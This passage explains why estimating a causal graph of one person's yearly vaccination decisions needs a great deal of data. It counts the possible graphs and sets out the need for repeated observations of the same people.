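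The larger graph needs far more data. Four variables allow 543 graphs within a single period. Each variable could also affect any of the four in the next period, which gives 16 possible arrows and 65,536 ways to include or omit them, for a total of about 36 million graphs. Knowing the order of events within a period reduces the number to about 4 million. If the same equations hold every year, the number of parameters doesn't grow with time, but this requires assuming that she doesn't change how she decides as she gets older.

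The data must also follow the same people. If half the women in one survey get vaccinated, and half the women in a different sample do a year later, researchers can't tell whether nobody changed her mind or everybody did. Even with data on the same people, a woman who has one chance a year to be vaccinated makes only ten choices in a decade, far fewer than the 400 or so needed to estimate even a constant probability to within 5 percentage points. Researchers therefore have to either pool many people and assume that they change in similar ways, or ask hypothetical questions more often and risk changing the answers by asking.
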